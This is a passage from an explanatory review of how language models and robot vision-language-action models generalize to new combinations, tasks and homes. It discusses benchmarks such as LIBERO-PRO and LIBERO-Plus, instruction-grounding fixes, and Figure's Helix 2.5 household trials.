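The disagreement with Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, is harder to settle. They trained models with 4 to 32 billion parameters to write small programs. A handful of examples taught the models to combine what they already knew if no shortcut could solve the examples, but ten times as many examples that allowed shortcuts did not. Reinforcement learning preserved this ability without extending it to longer combinations, whereas Yuan and colleagues saw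 it extend from pairs to longer chains. The tasks differ, so both methods would need to be tested on the same tasks to find out which result is more general.

### Which combinations the training data needs

On present evidence, a network can combine known parts in text if it has learned the parts well and its training included some genuine combinations and enough variety for it to treat similar parts as interchangeable. It also helps if the new combination has a familiar structure and is no longer than those in training. Networks can handle some longer combinations, such as chains of three and four string functions, but much less accurately.

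Training a model on skills separately is usually not enough to teach it to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) used reinforcement learning to teach language models separate mathematical skills. The models often scored above 69% on each skill but rarely solved problems that needed two of them together. Yuan and colleagues reply that this training never rewarded the models for combining skills. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) supports them. It found that training on combined tasks also improved the single skills, whereas training on single skills might not be enough for combined tasks. By that reasoning, when training time is limited, more of it should go to combined tasks than to single skills.

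Training on even very short combinations of actions can be enough for a model to predict moves it never saw. *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* (2026) trained transformers to predict how actions change the state of a small artificial world. In some worlds one action undoes another, so if the first leads from state A to state B, the second must lead from B back to A. Transformers trained on single actions learned almost none of the moves held back from training. Those trained on sequences of two actions, with the state in between hidden, got at least 93% of them right, and sequences of four were no better.

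The same method failed on another rule, that repeating an action three, four or five times returns the world to its starting state. It failed even with sequences of eight actions, which were long enough to contain the whole cycle. So practice with combinations does not reveal every regularity in the data.

The length of training also mattered. In the world with actions that undo each other, the transformer had learned all the moves in its training data after 1,200 training steps but needed 16,000 to get half of the held-back moves right. A developer who stopped training as soon as the training score was perfect would have had a network that was worse at moves it had not seen than one trained for longer.

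The most detailed evidence on variety comes from *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo, 2026). It builds on an earlier finding that networks trained on SCAN could use "jump" in new commands once researchers added more verbs to the training data. SCAN has only three other verbs that behave like "jump", and having more makes it easier to learn that verbs are interchangeable. Moisio and colleagues propose that the same holds for whole phrases. In their view, adding different constructions of one type, such as different ways to build a noun phrase, helps much more than adding sentences that use the same constructions with other words.

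One of their tests comes from COGS. The training data includes sentences like "Noah ate the cake on the plate", where a phrase like "on the plate" describes the object. The test includes sentences like "The pizza in the oven burned", where the phrase describes the subject. A transformer trained on the original data got none of the test sentences right. Repeating an earlier experiment, the team added another construction to the training data, as in "a man painting the spaceship". When it occurred in both subjects and objects, accuracy rose to 32%, although results varied widely between runs. When it occurred only in subjects, accuracy was 0.2%.

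Word order can't explain this, because both versions of the data included longer phrases at the start of a sentence. Moisio and colleagues' explanation is that the new construction has to share a position with the old one. Both then appear as objects, which is evidence that they are the same type of phrase, and one of them also appears as a subject. In further experiments, the team controlled for the amount of data. Across these experiments, greater diversity went with better generalisation, for phrases as much as for single words.

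Researchers disagree about whether such tests are fair. Geiger and colleagues proposed in 2019 that a fair training set should show every operation with every form of input that operation will have to handle. By that standard the pizza sentence is unfair, and failing it reveals little about transformers. Moisio and colleagues consider the standard too strict, because people easily understand sentences whose structure they have never encountered. The comparison with people is reasonable, but people have learned from years of other sentences, whereas the network was trained only on COGS.

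Positive results can also be misleading. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* argues that many may be artefacts of how researchers built their tests. There are too many ways to divide combinations between training and testing for anyone to try them all. Zhao and colleagues' reversed pair, for example, looked new but had the same answers as a pair in the training data, so testing on it could make a model look more capable than it was.

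### From small models to large ones

Zhao and colleagues saw much the same pattern at every size they trained. They also fine-tuned two existing models, of 8 and 14 billion adjustable numbers, on their letter puzzles, and performance again fell as the test puzzles became less like the fine-tuning data. Both models are small by 2026 standards, and the puzzles were so unlike ordinary text that neither could solve them before fine-tuning. The experiment shows that a larger model can be brittle on a skill it has just learned from narrow examples. It doesn't show how well such a model handles cooking or arithmetic, which appear in its training data in many forms. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure how far a question is from a large commercial model's training data, because developers keep that data secret.

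The specific failures of small networks are a poor guide to large models. Moisio and colleagues describe an experiment in which language models already trained on ordinary text had no trouble with sentences like the one about the pizza, because that text had contained the structure. The "jump" failure came from a network whose language had only 13 words. The dependence on varied training data is more likely to apply to large models too, because their data may lack varied examples of a specialised procedure, just as the small network's data had few verbs.

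The encouraging results have the same gap. Yuan and colleagues tested one 8-billion-parameter model on invented functions, and they say the effect still has to be shown in mathematics, programming and science. Large models do combine familiar material in ways that look new, and one way to test them without access to their training data is to use unfamiliar games with hidden rules. In text, a combination is finished once the right symbols are in the right order, but a robot that combines two familiar movements also has to get from the end of one to the start of the next without dropping what it is holding.

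## Robot arms that repeat a learned motion when the request changes

A robot that combines two familiar skills must handle objects as well as words. Researchers often test this in LIBERO, a simulator that Bo Liu and colleagues released in 2023. A simulated arm faces a table of groceries and crockery and receives a written instruction, such as "pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket". The usual test has 40 tasks in four sets. One set varies where the objects are, another varies the objects themselves, a third varies the goal but keeps the scene the same, and the last has longer tasks. Developers normally fine-tune a vision-language-action model (VLA) on demonstrations of these tasks and report how often it succeeds. Many now score above 90%.

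Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, object that the test reuses the training tasks, with the same instructions, objects and surroundings. Only the starting positions differ, by amounts too small to see. The robot chef would be tested on the same fifty dishes it trained on, in the same kitchen, with the pan moved a centimetre.

### When the bottle moves or disappears

Zhou and colleagues made their own version of the test, also called LIBERO-PRO. They changed the colour, texture and size of objects, moved objects to new positions, reworded instructions, set new goals, and altered the background and lighting. They tested three VLAs: OpenVLA, and π0 and π0.5 from the company Physical Intelligence. Each model attempted every task 50 times.

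Moving the objects and changing the goal reduced success far more than the other changes did. The main reported result is a drop in success rate from above 90% to 0.0%, but not every model fell that far under every change. When objects moved in the set of tasks with varied goals, π0.5 still succeeded 38% of the time, while the other two models never did. In a separate test, Zhou and colleagues moved the target object away from its usual place in steps. OpenVLA and π0 failed completely once it was more than 0.2 distance units away, while π0.5 could still succeed up to about 0.4.

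When the researchers replaced the salad dressing with a can of alphabet soup, the arm picked up the soup. When they removed the dressing without replacing it, the arm closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood. When they replaced the instruction with random letters, the arm still fetched the dressing. One model could put a bowl on the stove and could turn the stove on, but it consistently failed when a single instruction combined the two tasks.

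The bottle was there in every demonstration, so training never required the policy to check for it before grasping. A person reaching for a missing bottle would notice before closing their hand.

### Seven kinds of change

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a larger study published the same month, tested ten models. It varied seven factors one at a time: the layout of objects, the position of the outside camera, the arm's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, and image noise such as blur or fog. The table gives success rates in per cent for four of the models.

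| Model | Original test | Camera moved | Arm starts in another pose | Instruction reworded | New background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 25.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 78.5 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 80.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 92.4 |

Averaged over all ten models, moving the camera lowered the success rate by 62 percentage points, and changing the arm's starting pose lowered it by 60. Image noise lowered it by 40 points, changes to layout and lighting by about 30 each, rewording the request by 25 and a new background by 23. Fei and colleagues summarise the worst results as a fall from 95% to below 30% "under modest perturbations". Some of the camera changes were not that modest, such as moving the camera up to twice as far away or swinging it round the scene by as much as 75 degrees, but a person watching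 through that camera would still have found the bottle.

A second camera on the robot's wrist helped a great deal when the outside camera moved. OpenVLA-OFT, which has a wrist camera, scored 59.7%, while a version without it scored 16.8%. With both camera images blacked out, success fell to almost nothing, so the models were relying on the images rather than simply replaying a recorded motion. But they had learned to use the images only from familiar viewpoints.

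Combined changes also reduced success more than their separate effects would suggest. In a further test, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 57% of the time with a moved camera and 39% with a changed starting pose. If the two effects were independent, it would have succeeded about 23% of the time with both changes, but it succeeded only 19% of the time. A kitchen that is new to a robot differs in many ways at once, so tests that change one thing at a time probably overestimate how well the models would do there.

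### How a policy can learn to ignore its instructions

A training set might have two scenes. In scene A, a can of soup is on the left and a carton of milk on the right, and the instruction is always to fetch the soup. In scene B, the milk is on the left and the soup on the right, the tablecloth is blue, and the instruction is always to fetch the milk. In every demonstration, the arm fetches the requested item.

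Now compare two policies. One reads the instruction and finds the named object. The other ignores the instruction and has learned "plain table, fetch the soup; blue tablecloth, fetch the milk". Suppose each gives the demonstrated movement a probability of 0.9. Both then have the same training loss, the quantity that behaviour cloning tries to make small:

$$-\ln 0.9 \approx 0.105.$$

If every training request in scene A is for soup, a policy that follows the request and one that only recognizes the scene do equally well, so training does not favor the first. They differ only when someone asks for the milk in scene A, and then the policy that follows the request fetches the milk while the other brings soup.

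The tablecloth is a shortcut, like the tomatoes on the counter that always signaled pasta to the robot chef. A network may well learn such a cue first, because using it only requires telling two pictures apart, while following the instruction requires linking a word to an object and the object to a place.

More varied instructions would remove the tie. If half the demonstrations in each scene were for the soup and half for the milk, a policy that ignored the instruction could at best give each movement a probability of 0.5. Its loss would be at least 0.69, so training would favour using the instruction. This effect would be weak if few demonstrations differed. If only one in a hundred were for the less common object, the best policy that ignored the instruction would have a loss of 0.056, compared with zero for a policy that followed it perfectly.

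Robot data is also lopsided because, as Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *APT*, each demonstration contains many camera images and movements but only one instruction. Once the gripper is halfway to the milk, the camera image alone is usually enough to predict the next movement. So even in a well-mixed training set, the instruction may matter only in the first moments of each demonstration.

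### Why rewording an instruction is a poor test

Rewording the instruction had the second smallest effect of the seven changes in LIBERO-Plus. This does not show that the models understood language well, because a policy that ignores language would act the same whether told to "push the plate" or "propel the flat surface used for holding food".

Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, and its success on the set with varied objects hardly changed. Success dropped sharply only on the longer tasks. They then changed the goal, for example by asking for butter in a scene where the training instruction had always asked for alphabet soup. The butter was already on the table, but success fell to nearly zero, and recordings show the arm picking up the soup.

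Changing the goal is a stronger test than removing the instruction. A policy that does the usual task when the instruction is blank, or is random letters as in LIBERO-PRO, may still be able to follow a clear instruction, because the usual task is a reasonable default. But a reasonable default can't explain why the arm brings the soup when the instruction clearly names the butter. Neither can poor grasping, since the arm completes the old task smoothly.

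OpenVLA lost 50 percentage points and π0 lost 33 when their instructions were reworded, so the wording influenced what those models did, even if they did not understand it well. Fei and colleagues' conclusion that almost all the models ignore their instructions is therefore too sweeping.

Scores on separate sets of tasks fit the tablecloth example. With reworded instructions, OpenVLA-OFT scored 99.0% on the set with varied objects, where the scene alone shows what to do, but 53.2% on the set where the same scene comes with different goals. In the second set, the model had to use the words in training because the picture did not show which goal was meant, so it did worse when the words were unfamiliar. Eight of the other nine models also did worse on reworded goals than on reworded objects, and the ninth, OpenVLA, did about equally badly on both. The same model can therefore rely on language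 in one set of tasks and ignore it in another, depending on whether it needed language in training.

*LIBERO-PRO* reports confusing results on rewording. Its introduction says the models are severely sensitive to even small changes of wording, but its results section describes them as apparently stable under such changes and attributes the stability to overfitting.

### Reaching the right object and failing to pick it up

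An arm can also reach for the right object and then fumble it. A single success rate counts this the same as fetching the wrong object, although the two failures need different fixes.

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Intention to Execution*, tested models on INT-ACT, a set of 50 simulated tasks. It builds on SimplerEnv, a simulator designed to match how models perform on real robots, and the tasks resemble those in BridgeV2, a large collection of real robot demonstrations. They recorded separately whether the gripper came close to the correct object at any moment, whether it grasped that object, and whether it finished the task. They call the first measure intention, and it is based on where the gripper went.

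A version of π0 fine-tuned on BridgeV2 approached the right object in 84.5% of attempts, grasped it in 54.4% and finished the task in 30.4%. Magma, which was trained on both robot data and ordinary questions about images, scored 85.4%, 46.5% and 21.6%. The team interprets these results to mean that the vision-language model inside a VLA provides a good general idea of what to do, but the rest of the system often can't carry it out.

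Part of this gap exists even on the original, familiar tasks, where the fine-tuned π0 went to the right object 99.0% of the time but finished only 47.6% of the tasks. It finished 49.3% when the object to pick up was not in BridgeV2. Success fell to 24.4% when an unfamiliar destination, a keyboard or a wheel, replaced the usual plate. For some models, the chance of grasping the same object changed by up to 40 percentage points when only the destination changed. Picking up a carrot should not depend on where it will go next, but in a network trained as a single piece, any part of the input can disturb any part of the movement.

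The intention score can also overstate how well a model understands a request. Many of the scenes contained little besides the object and its destination, so an arm that headed for the only loose item would score well. When Fang and colleagues asked for "rabbit's favorite vegetable" instead of a carrot, intention scores were good as long as no confusing object was present. When they added a toy rabbit, the fine-tuned π0 often went for the wrong object. A request for the juice squeezed from an orange misled every model they examined when an orange was also on the table. Across all tasks that combined such a description with distracting objects, the fine-tuned π0 approached the right object in only 38.9% of attempts.

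The vision-language model inside π0 showed considerable understanding of similar questions before it was trained on robot data. Fang and colleagues take this as evidence that robot training damages abilities the model already had. When they fine-tuned π0 on paraphrased instructions, its aim recovered for instructions with an unusual verb, but the model still went wrong on instructions with a negation, such as "put the carrot on the plate, not the towel".

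These models look much better at choosing objects than the ones in LIBERO-PRO, partly because the scenes are uncluttered. The training data probably helps too. BridgeV2 covers far more situations than LIBERO's 40 tasks, so a model is less likely to be able to guess the instruction from how a scene looks.

### Knowing a word only in certain places

A policy can use the instruction and still take a shortcut. In *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026) put an apple, an orange, a Rubik's cube, a mug and a marker pen on a simulated table and asked the arm to grasp one of them. Their main model was SmolVLA, a small VLA with 450 million parameters.

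When each of the five objects stayed within its own 4-by-6-centimetre patch of table, SmolVLA grasped the requested one in 90% of attempts. All five were always present, so it must have used the instruction to choose between them. But it didn't need to recognise a mug, because it could have learned to associate the word "mug" with a certain patch of the table.

Emukpere and colleagues tested this by letting each object appear in three of five patches during training and then putting it in one of the other two. The arm had seen every object and had practised grasping in every patch. It grasped the named object in 44% of attempts on familiar pairings of object and patch, and in 0% on new ones. It grasped any object, named or not, in 57% of attempts on familiar pairings and 31% on new ones. The arm finished within 5 centimetres of the named object every time on familiar pairings, but only 2%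 of the time on new ones.

The arm could handle the word and the place separately but failed when they were combined, much like a model that learns "jump" but can't carry out "jump twice".

Scattering the objects at random over the whole table removed the link between words and places. SmolVLA's success fell to 2%, and increasing the demonstrations from 10,000 to 100,000 did not help. The same increase took the larger π0.5 from 4% to 6%. Random placement made the shortcut useless, but the models still mostly failed to learn the harder skill, so it isn't safe to assume that any kind of variety will work.

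The phrase "robust skills" in the title is an overstatement, however. When a single object was placed at random on the table, SmolVLA picked it up in only 15% of attempts, even though there was nothing else to choose. Emukpere and colleagues take this as evidence that the model can learn to grasp in general. It is better than 2%, but an arm that fails to pick up a lone apple 85% of the time has a problem with reaching and grasping as well as with language. The 31% rate for grasping any object is also hard to interpret, because an arm that goes to one of five occupied patches will sometimes grasp an object by luck.

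### Repairs

Fei and colleagues tried the most direct fix, adding the changes to the training data. They generated more than 20,000 successful demonstrations with new cameras, lighting, backgrounds, wording, noise and extra objects, and used them to fine-tune OpenVLA-OFT further. Its score on the final LIBERO-Plus test rose from 67.9% to 79.5%, mostly because it improved on the kinds of change included in the new data. With moved cameras, its score rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, although the training cameras were only about 5 degrees away from the test ones. With different starting poses for the arm, which the new data didn't include, its score rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

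A high LIBERO-Plus score therefore means different things depending on how a model was trained. *RoboSeed* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps the conditions separate by testing a model trained on the original LIBERO, with no further training on the altered scenes. This better tests how a model copes with something new. The overall score also averages thousands of variants, so strong results on lighting and backgrounds can hide a weakness elsewhere.

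Two other repairs aim directly at instructions. One is LangForce, a method that rewards a policy when the instruction makes a difference to its movements. The quantity it tries to increase is the conditional mutual information between movements and instructions, which is the average of

$$\ln \frac{\pi(a \mid v, \ell)}{\pi(a \mid v)}$$

where $a$ is the movement, $v$ is the camera image and $\ell$ is the instruction. The top line is the probability of the movement given both image and instruction, and the bottom line is its probability given the image alone. In a scene where people ask for soup and milk equally often, a good reader might give the right movement a probability of 0.9, compared with 0.5 for a policy that sees only the image. The logarithm of 0.9/0.5 is 0.59, so reading earns a reward. If the scene always comes with the same instruction, the image alone is enough to reach 0.9,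 and the reward is zero. The method can therefore strengthen a policy's use of language, but it still needs training scenes in which the instruction carries some information.

APT, short for action expert pretraining, addresses a different part of the problem. Many VLAs combine a pretrained vision-language model with an "action expert", a network that turns the model's output into movements. The action expert usually starts with random weights. Xu and colleagues think that it learns shortcuts early in training, and that the resulting updates to the vision-language model damage its language ability.

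Their remedy has two stages. First they train the action expert on images and movements with no instructions at all, leaving the vision-language model unchanged. Then they add the instructions and train on everything. They describe the finished policy with a formula:

$$\pi(a \mid v, \ell) \propto \pi^p(a \mid v)\,\mathcal{L}(\ell \mid v, a)$$

The first factor is how likely a movement is given only the image. The second is how well the instruction fits that movement. Suppose the image alone gives a 0.7 probability that the arm reaches for the soup and 0.3 that it reaches for the butter. The instruction asks for butter, so its fit is 0.95 for the butter reach and 0.05 for the soup reach. The products are 0.285 for butter and 0.035 for soup. Rescaled to sum to 1, they give a probability of about 0.89 that the arm reaches for the butter. The network is supposed to learn the equivalent of the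 second factor in the second stage, rather than calculate it separately.

The method tries to stop the robot from ignoring instructions by first hiding them from it. In a simulated test with objects that were new to the arm, success was 84% with this first stage and 56% without it. Simply preventing the action expert's corrections from reaching the vision-language model gave 58%. These results are good evidence that the first stage helps, but weaker evidence for Xu and colleagues' explanation, because a better-trained action expert might also just be better at moving.

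They also compared several methods on two of the LIBERO-PRO changes. In one, objects swap places while the instruction stays the same, and in the other, the instruction names a different object in the same scene. The table gives percentages averaged over the four sets of tasks.

| Method | Objects swapped | Another object named | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| π0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
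| π0.5 | 21 | 1 | 11 |
| LangForce | 7 | 21 | 14 |
| APT | 27 | 28 | 27 |

π0.5 coped with some moved objects and almost never with a new request, while LangForce had the opposite pattern. Xu and colleagues suggest that LangForce relies so heavily on the instruction that it neglects where things are. They have a competing method, so the figures for LangForce need confirmation from someone else. APT was not better everywhere: when objects swapped places in the set with varied goals, it scored 10% and π0.5 scored 38%. According to Xu and colleagues, APT usually went for the right object there but often failed to get round obstacles.

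Even APT averaged only 27% over the two changes, although many VLAs score above 90% on the unaltered tasks. *Dismantling the Illusion of Vision-Language-Action Models Competence via Explicit Distributional Shifts* (2026) reports similar results on LIBERO-Gen, another altered version of the test. The best model it tested, π0.5, scored 64.0% on new spatial combinations and 21.2% on new combinations of tasks. VLAs in 2026 cope better with a changed scene than those of 2025, particularly after training on similar changes, but they are still poor at carrying out a new request in a familiar scene.

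### What simulation cannot show

These tests depend on simulation because running 10,030 altered tasks on a real arm would take too long. A simulator also lets researchers move one bottle and leave everything else unchanged. But it doesn't reproduce every difficulty of handling real objects, such as slippery packaging or a jar that is heavier than it looks, so a model that passes may still fail in a real kitchen. Fang and colleagues criticise LIBERO in particular for its simple graphics and for demonstrations that hardly vary.

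The failures may not carry over directly either. Most of these models had just been fine-tuned on a narrow set of tasks, which encourages the habits the tests expose. The results show how easily a VLA can stop using language under such training, but not how often this happens to a robot trained in many real places.

Some trials on real robots show the same pattern. Gao and colleagues, who used physical arms in their taxonomy study, also found that moving the camera caused serious problems. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 and their own model, APT, on 30 real demonstrations per task and asked each to put a named object in a named container. With familiar objects, π0.5 succeeded in 27 of 30 attempts and APT in 29. With new objects, and in some trials a new container and surroundings too, π0.5 succeeded in 36 of 80 attempts and APT in 61.

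Both models could also put items in a storage box and close it, and both could put an object on a plate. When a single instruction asked for the two tasks in a row, π0.5 almost always failed. It typically kept trying to put everything in the box, including the object meant for the plate. APT usually switched to the second task, though sometimes before finishing the first.

Real trials like these are small, and the team that ran them also built one of the two models. But they are harder to pass with a memorised motion, since nobody can put a real bottle back in exactly the same place. Physical Intelligence has since tested a later model, π0.7, on requests that go against the habits in its training data, and other teams are relying on much broader data to prevent such habits from forming.

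## Unfamiliar homes and single demonstrations: what varied training data achieves

The arms in LIBERO could ignore the word "butter" because the scene alone had always determined the task. Broader training data should leave a robot with fewer such habits, and two companies published encouraging results in 2026. Figure, a Californian company, sent its humanoid robots to do familiar chores in 30 homes they had never entered. Generalist AI, which trains models for robots, reported that its GEN-1.5 model can attempt a new task after one demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds. The evidence that robots can cope with new surroundings is much stronger than the evidence that they can cope with new tasks.

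### Three chores in thirty homes

Announcing the test of Figure's Helix 2.5 model, the company's founder wrote that Figure had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and was "doing tasks without any new training" (Adcock, 2026). The tasks were not new to the robot, because Figure had already trained it to tidy up toys, fold towels and make beds using data from other places.

The homes, toys, towels and bedding were all unfamiliar to the robot. According to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026), Figure set the test objects aside before the experiments began, and an AI model and then human reviewers checked that none appeared in the training data for the chores. Figure used a separate version of the robot's model for each chore and kept it unchanged across all 30 homes. This would be like the robot chef cooking three of its fifty dishes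 in 30 unfamiliar kitchens.

Before it learned the chores, Helix 2.5 trained on Index, a large dataset of people's everyday behaviour. According to Figure's *Introducing Index*, the company gathers this data from the public through an app because data from vendors fell short in quantity, variety and quality. To measure what Index contributed, Figure trained another set of policies from random weights on the same chore data. It evaluated both sets blind and under the same conditions. Park (2026), in *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*, copied the counts from Figure's chart.

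| Chore | What counted as success | Without Index | With Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying | all 13 to 15 toys in a basket | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Towels | four towels folded and in a basket | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Bed | pillows and duvet corners at the top, duvet smooth | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All three | | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

The robot got no credit for doing part of a chore, had time limits such as one minute per toy, and failed an attempt if a person had to step in for safety. It could therefore handle each object fairly reliably and still score low. If a robot had the same independent chance with each of 14 toys, it would need to succeed with about 94% of them to clear the room 40% of the time, because $0.937^{14} \approx 0.40$. By the same calculation, the version without Index would have managed about 81% of the toys.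 Real failures probably cluster in difficult rooms, so this conversion is rough, but it suggests that a much smaller improvement per toy produced the eightfold rise in cleared rooms.

When a grasp or a fold went wrong, the robot sometimes backed away, changed its stance or walked round the bed to try from the other side, according to Wallstreetcn's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*. Figure credits Index for these retries too. They are a form of trying and checking, the fourth step of fallback reasoning, although the robot was still working towards a goal it had practised.

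Index clearly helped, but Figure's comparison doesn't separate the effect of the data's variety from the effect of its amount. The baseline also had no pretraining. A stronger baseline would have started the new policies from a ready-made vision-language model, as Figure did with its previous model, Helix 02.

It is also unclear how much practice Index itself gave. Figure says none of the three chores made up more than 1.90% of the pretraining data, but the dataset is huge. Wallstreetcn reports that it grows by about 35 minutes of human experience every second, or roughly 50,000 hours a day, so 1% of one day's data would be about 500 hours.

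Nobody outside Figure appears to have repeated the test. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that the results are the company's own and have not been independently peer reviewed. Adcock also posted four hours of video from the homes, which lets outsiders see the robot at work but not check the count of 420 attempts. Others in the industry say that the robot can't generalise at all, according to Sina Tech's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026). If Figure's counts are right, that criticism is too harsh for new homes and objects, but the test included no new chores, so it doesn't show whether the robot can generalise to those.

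### Why variety should help

There is a mathematical reason to expect that data from many homes will help in another home. Shai Ben-David and colleagues set it out in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains* (2010). Their result concerns yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a picture shows a towel:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{new}}(h) \le \varepsilon_{\text{old}}(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d + \lambda$$

Here $h$ is the rule a system has learned. $\varepsilon_{\text{old}}(h)$ is the share of pictures it gets wrong in the homes it trained on, and $\varepsilon_{\text{new}}(h)$ is the share it gets wrong in new homes. $\lambda$ is the sum of these two errors for the single rule that does best on old and new homes together.

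The distance $d$ depends on the rules the system could have learned. For any two of these rules, the gap is the difference between how often they disagree on pictures from the old homes and how often they disagree on pictures from the new ones. If they disagree on 10% of the old pictures and 40% of the new ones, the gap is 0.30. The distance $d$ is twice the largest gap for any pair of rules. A change of wallpaper therefore adds nothing to $d$ if none of the rules' answers depend on the wallpaper.

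Suppose the learned rule is wrong on 5% of pictures in the old homes, the largest gap is 0.30, and the best single rule is wrong 1% of the time in each kind of home. The error in new homes is then at most

$$0.05 + 0.30 + 0.02 = 0.37.$$

This follows from comparing the learned rule with the best one. In the old homes, they can disagree on at most 6% of pictures, because one of them is wrong whenever they disagree. In the new homes, their disagreement can rise by at most 30 percentage points, to 36%. The learned rule can also be wrong where both rules make the same mistake, which adds at most another 1%.

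The bound only rules out errors above 37%, and the system's actual error on the new pictures could be just 2%. The 0.30 comes from whichever two rules are the pair whose disagreement grows most, and the learned rule may not be one of them. A large distance is therefore a reason to test a robot rather than a forecast that it will fail.

Training on pictures from more homes can narrow the gap between the training homes and new ones. Suppose all the training pictures come from one home with white towels and blue blankets. Identifying towels by their white colour and identifying them by their shape will give the same answers there, but very different answers in a home with blue towels. In pictures from a hundred homes, the two rules already disagree, so the gap between old and new homes is smaller. Training can also rule out the colour rule, because it gives wrong answers on some of those pictures.

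However, variety can also make the training data harder to learn, which raises the first term of the bound. This happened when Emukpere and colleagues scattered objects at random over the table.

New tasks are a different matter. Suppose one household wants its towels rolled instead of folded, and nobody tells the robot. The same pile of towels now calls for different movements, so no single rule can be right in both places, and $\lambda$ is large however many homes the training data covers. If someone does tell the robot, the instruction is unlike those in the data, and the distance may be so large that the bound permits almost any error. (Strictly, the theorem covers single yes-or-no decisions, not the long chains of movements that a robot makes.)

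### More places or more practice in each

In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024) studied the effects of variety and quantity in training data separately. People used hand-held grippers to record more than 40,000 demonstrations of tasks such as pouring water and putting a computer mouse in its place. The team then trained policies on different numbers of environments, objects and demonstrations, and tested them in more than 15,000 trials on real robots.

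Performance in new environments with new objects improved roughly as a power law in the number of training environments and objects, meaning that each doubling removed about the same fraction of the remaining shortfall. If a doubling removed 30% of it, for example, a policy 40 points short of a perfect score would be 28 points short after one doubling and about 20 after two. Each doubling requires twice as many new environments as the last.

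Repeating demonstrations in the same place with the same object soon stopped helping. The practical advice is to record a moderate number of demonstrations in each of many places, using a different object in each. Fifty demonstrations in each of 32 places would be a better use of time than 1,600 in one place. When Lin and colleagues followed this plan, four people collected enough data in one afternoon to train policies that succeeded about 90% of the time on two new tasks in unfamiliar surroundings.

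This is stronger evidence for variety than Figure's comparison, since the team varied the number of places separately from the number of demonstrations. But each policy learned only one task. The study shows how to prepare a robot to pour water in an unfamiliar kitchen, and doesn't cover requests for tasks it wasn't trained on, such as freezing the water.

Homes vary more than single tabletops, and a useful robot has to do more than one chore in them. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) describes generalisation as a bigger challenge for robotics than agility or dexterity. The company trained versions of its π0.5 model on data from between three and about a hundred homes. It then had a two-armed wheeled robot do chores, such as putting dishes in a sink, in homes outside that data. The robot got further with its chores as the number of training homes rose. With about a hundred, it did roughly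 as well as a version that had also trained on data from the test homes.

That comparison shows what the robot could do without the unfamiliarity. Once the two versions perform alike, most of the remaining failures come from the chores being hard, and training in more homes won't fix those. The scores measured how much of each chore the robot completed, so they can't be compared directly with Figure's stricter success rates.

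In addition to the training homes, π0.5 learned from other robots and from pictures and text on the web, and it did considerably worse when Physical Intelligence left that material out. But broad training doesn't protect against every kind of change. After fine-tuning on LIBERO, π0.5 still almost never succeeded when asked for a different object in a familiar scene.

Later work has used much larger datasets. *RDT2* describes a robot model trained on more than 10,000 hours of household demonstrations, again recorded with a hand-held device. The model is meant to follow instructions and control different robots without new training for each situation. Hand-held devices make it practical to collect this much data because people can record demonstrations in many homes without taking a robot to each one.

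Figure also measured how its model improved with more data. It pretrained four models of the same size on different-sized portions of Index, the largest portion eight times the size of the smallest, and then gave them all the same training on robot data. Each doubling of the human data reduced the models' error in predicting the robot's next movement by a regular amount. Figure used the results from the three smaller portions to forecast the error of the model pretrained on the largest, before training it. The forecast was off by 0.54% of the total improvement.

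Figure's forecast is about how well a model predicts the next movement, while Lin and colleagues' power law is about how well a robot completes a task. Good predictions don't guarantee the right behavior. The policies in the tablecloth example had identical prediction losses but brought different groceries. Figure's forecast helps to decide whether collecting more data is worth the money, but not how many homes' worth of recordings would raise the success rate for tidying from 40% to 95%.

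Some evidence suggests that the new approach also needs less chore data. Figure compared Helix 2.5 with a Helix 02 policy trained on data from the place where it worked. Wallstreetcn reports that Helix 2.5 reached a comparable success rate with half as much chore data, and then did the same chores in the 30 homes.

New objects can still be hard. NVIDIA's *GR00T N1.5*, which describes a model for humanoid robots, reports a 15% success rate on unfamiliar objects without extra training, compared with 0% for the previous version. The rate rose to 55% after training that included videos of people handling those objects. Because the videos made the objects familiar, the 15% is the better measure of how well the model handles objects it wasn't trained on.

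### When the task itself is new

The AGNOSTOS benchmark tests new tasks more directly. Jiaming Zhou and colleagues (not the team behind LIBERO-PRO) introduced it in *Exploring the Limits of Vision-Language-Action Manipulations in Cross-task Generalization* (2025). Models train on 18 simulated tasks and then attempt 23 others. Thirteen of these share a kind of object or movement with the training tasks, and the other ten differ more.

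VLAs with broad pretraining did poorly on the new tasks. The team got better results with a method that retrieves demonstrations of relevant familiar tasks, writes them out as text and gives them to a language model along with the new task's instruction. The model then predicts the arm's movements. Even with this help, a language model of 72 billion parameters succeeded only about 38% of the time on the thirteen related tasks and 20% on the other ten, or 30% overall. These are short tasks in a simulator, so the scores aren't comparable with those for making a bed.

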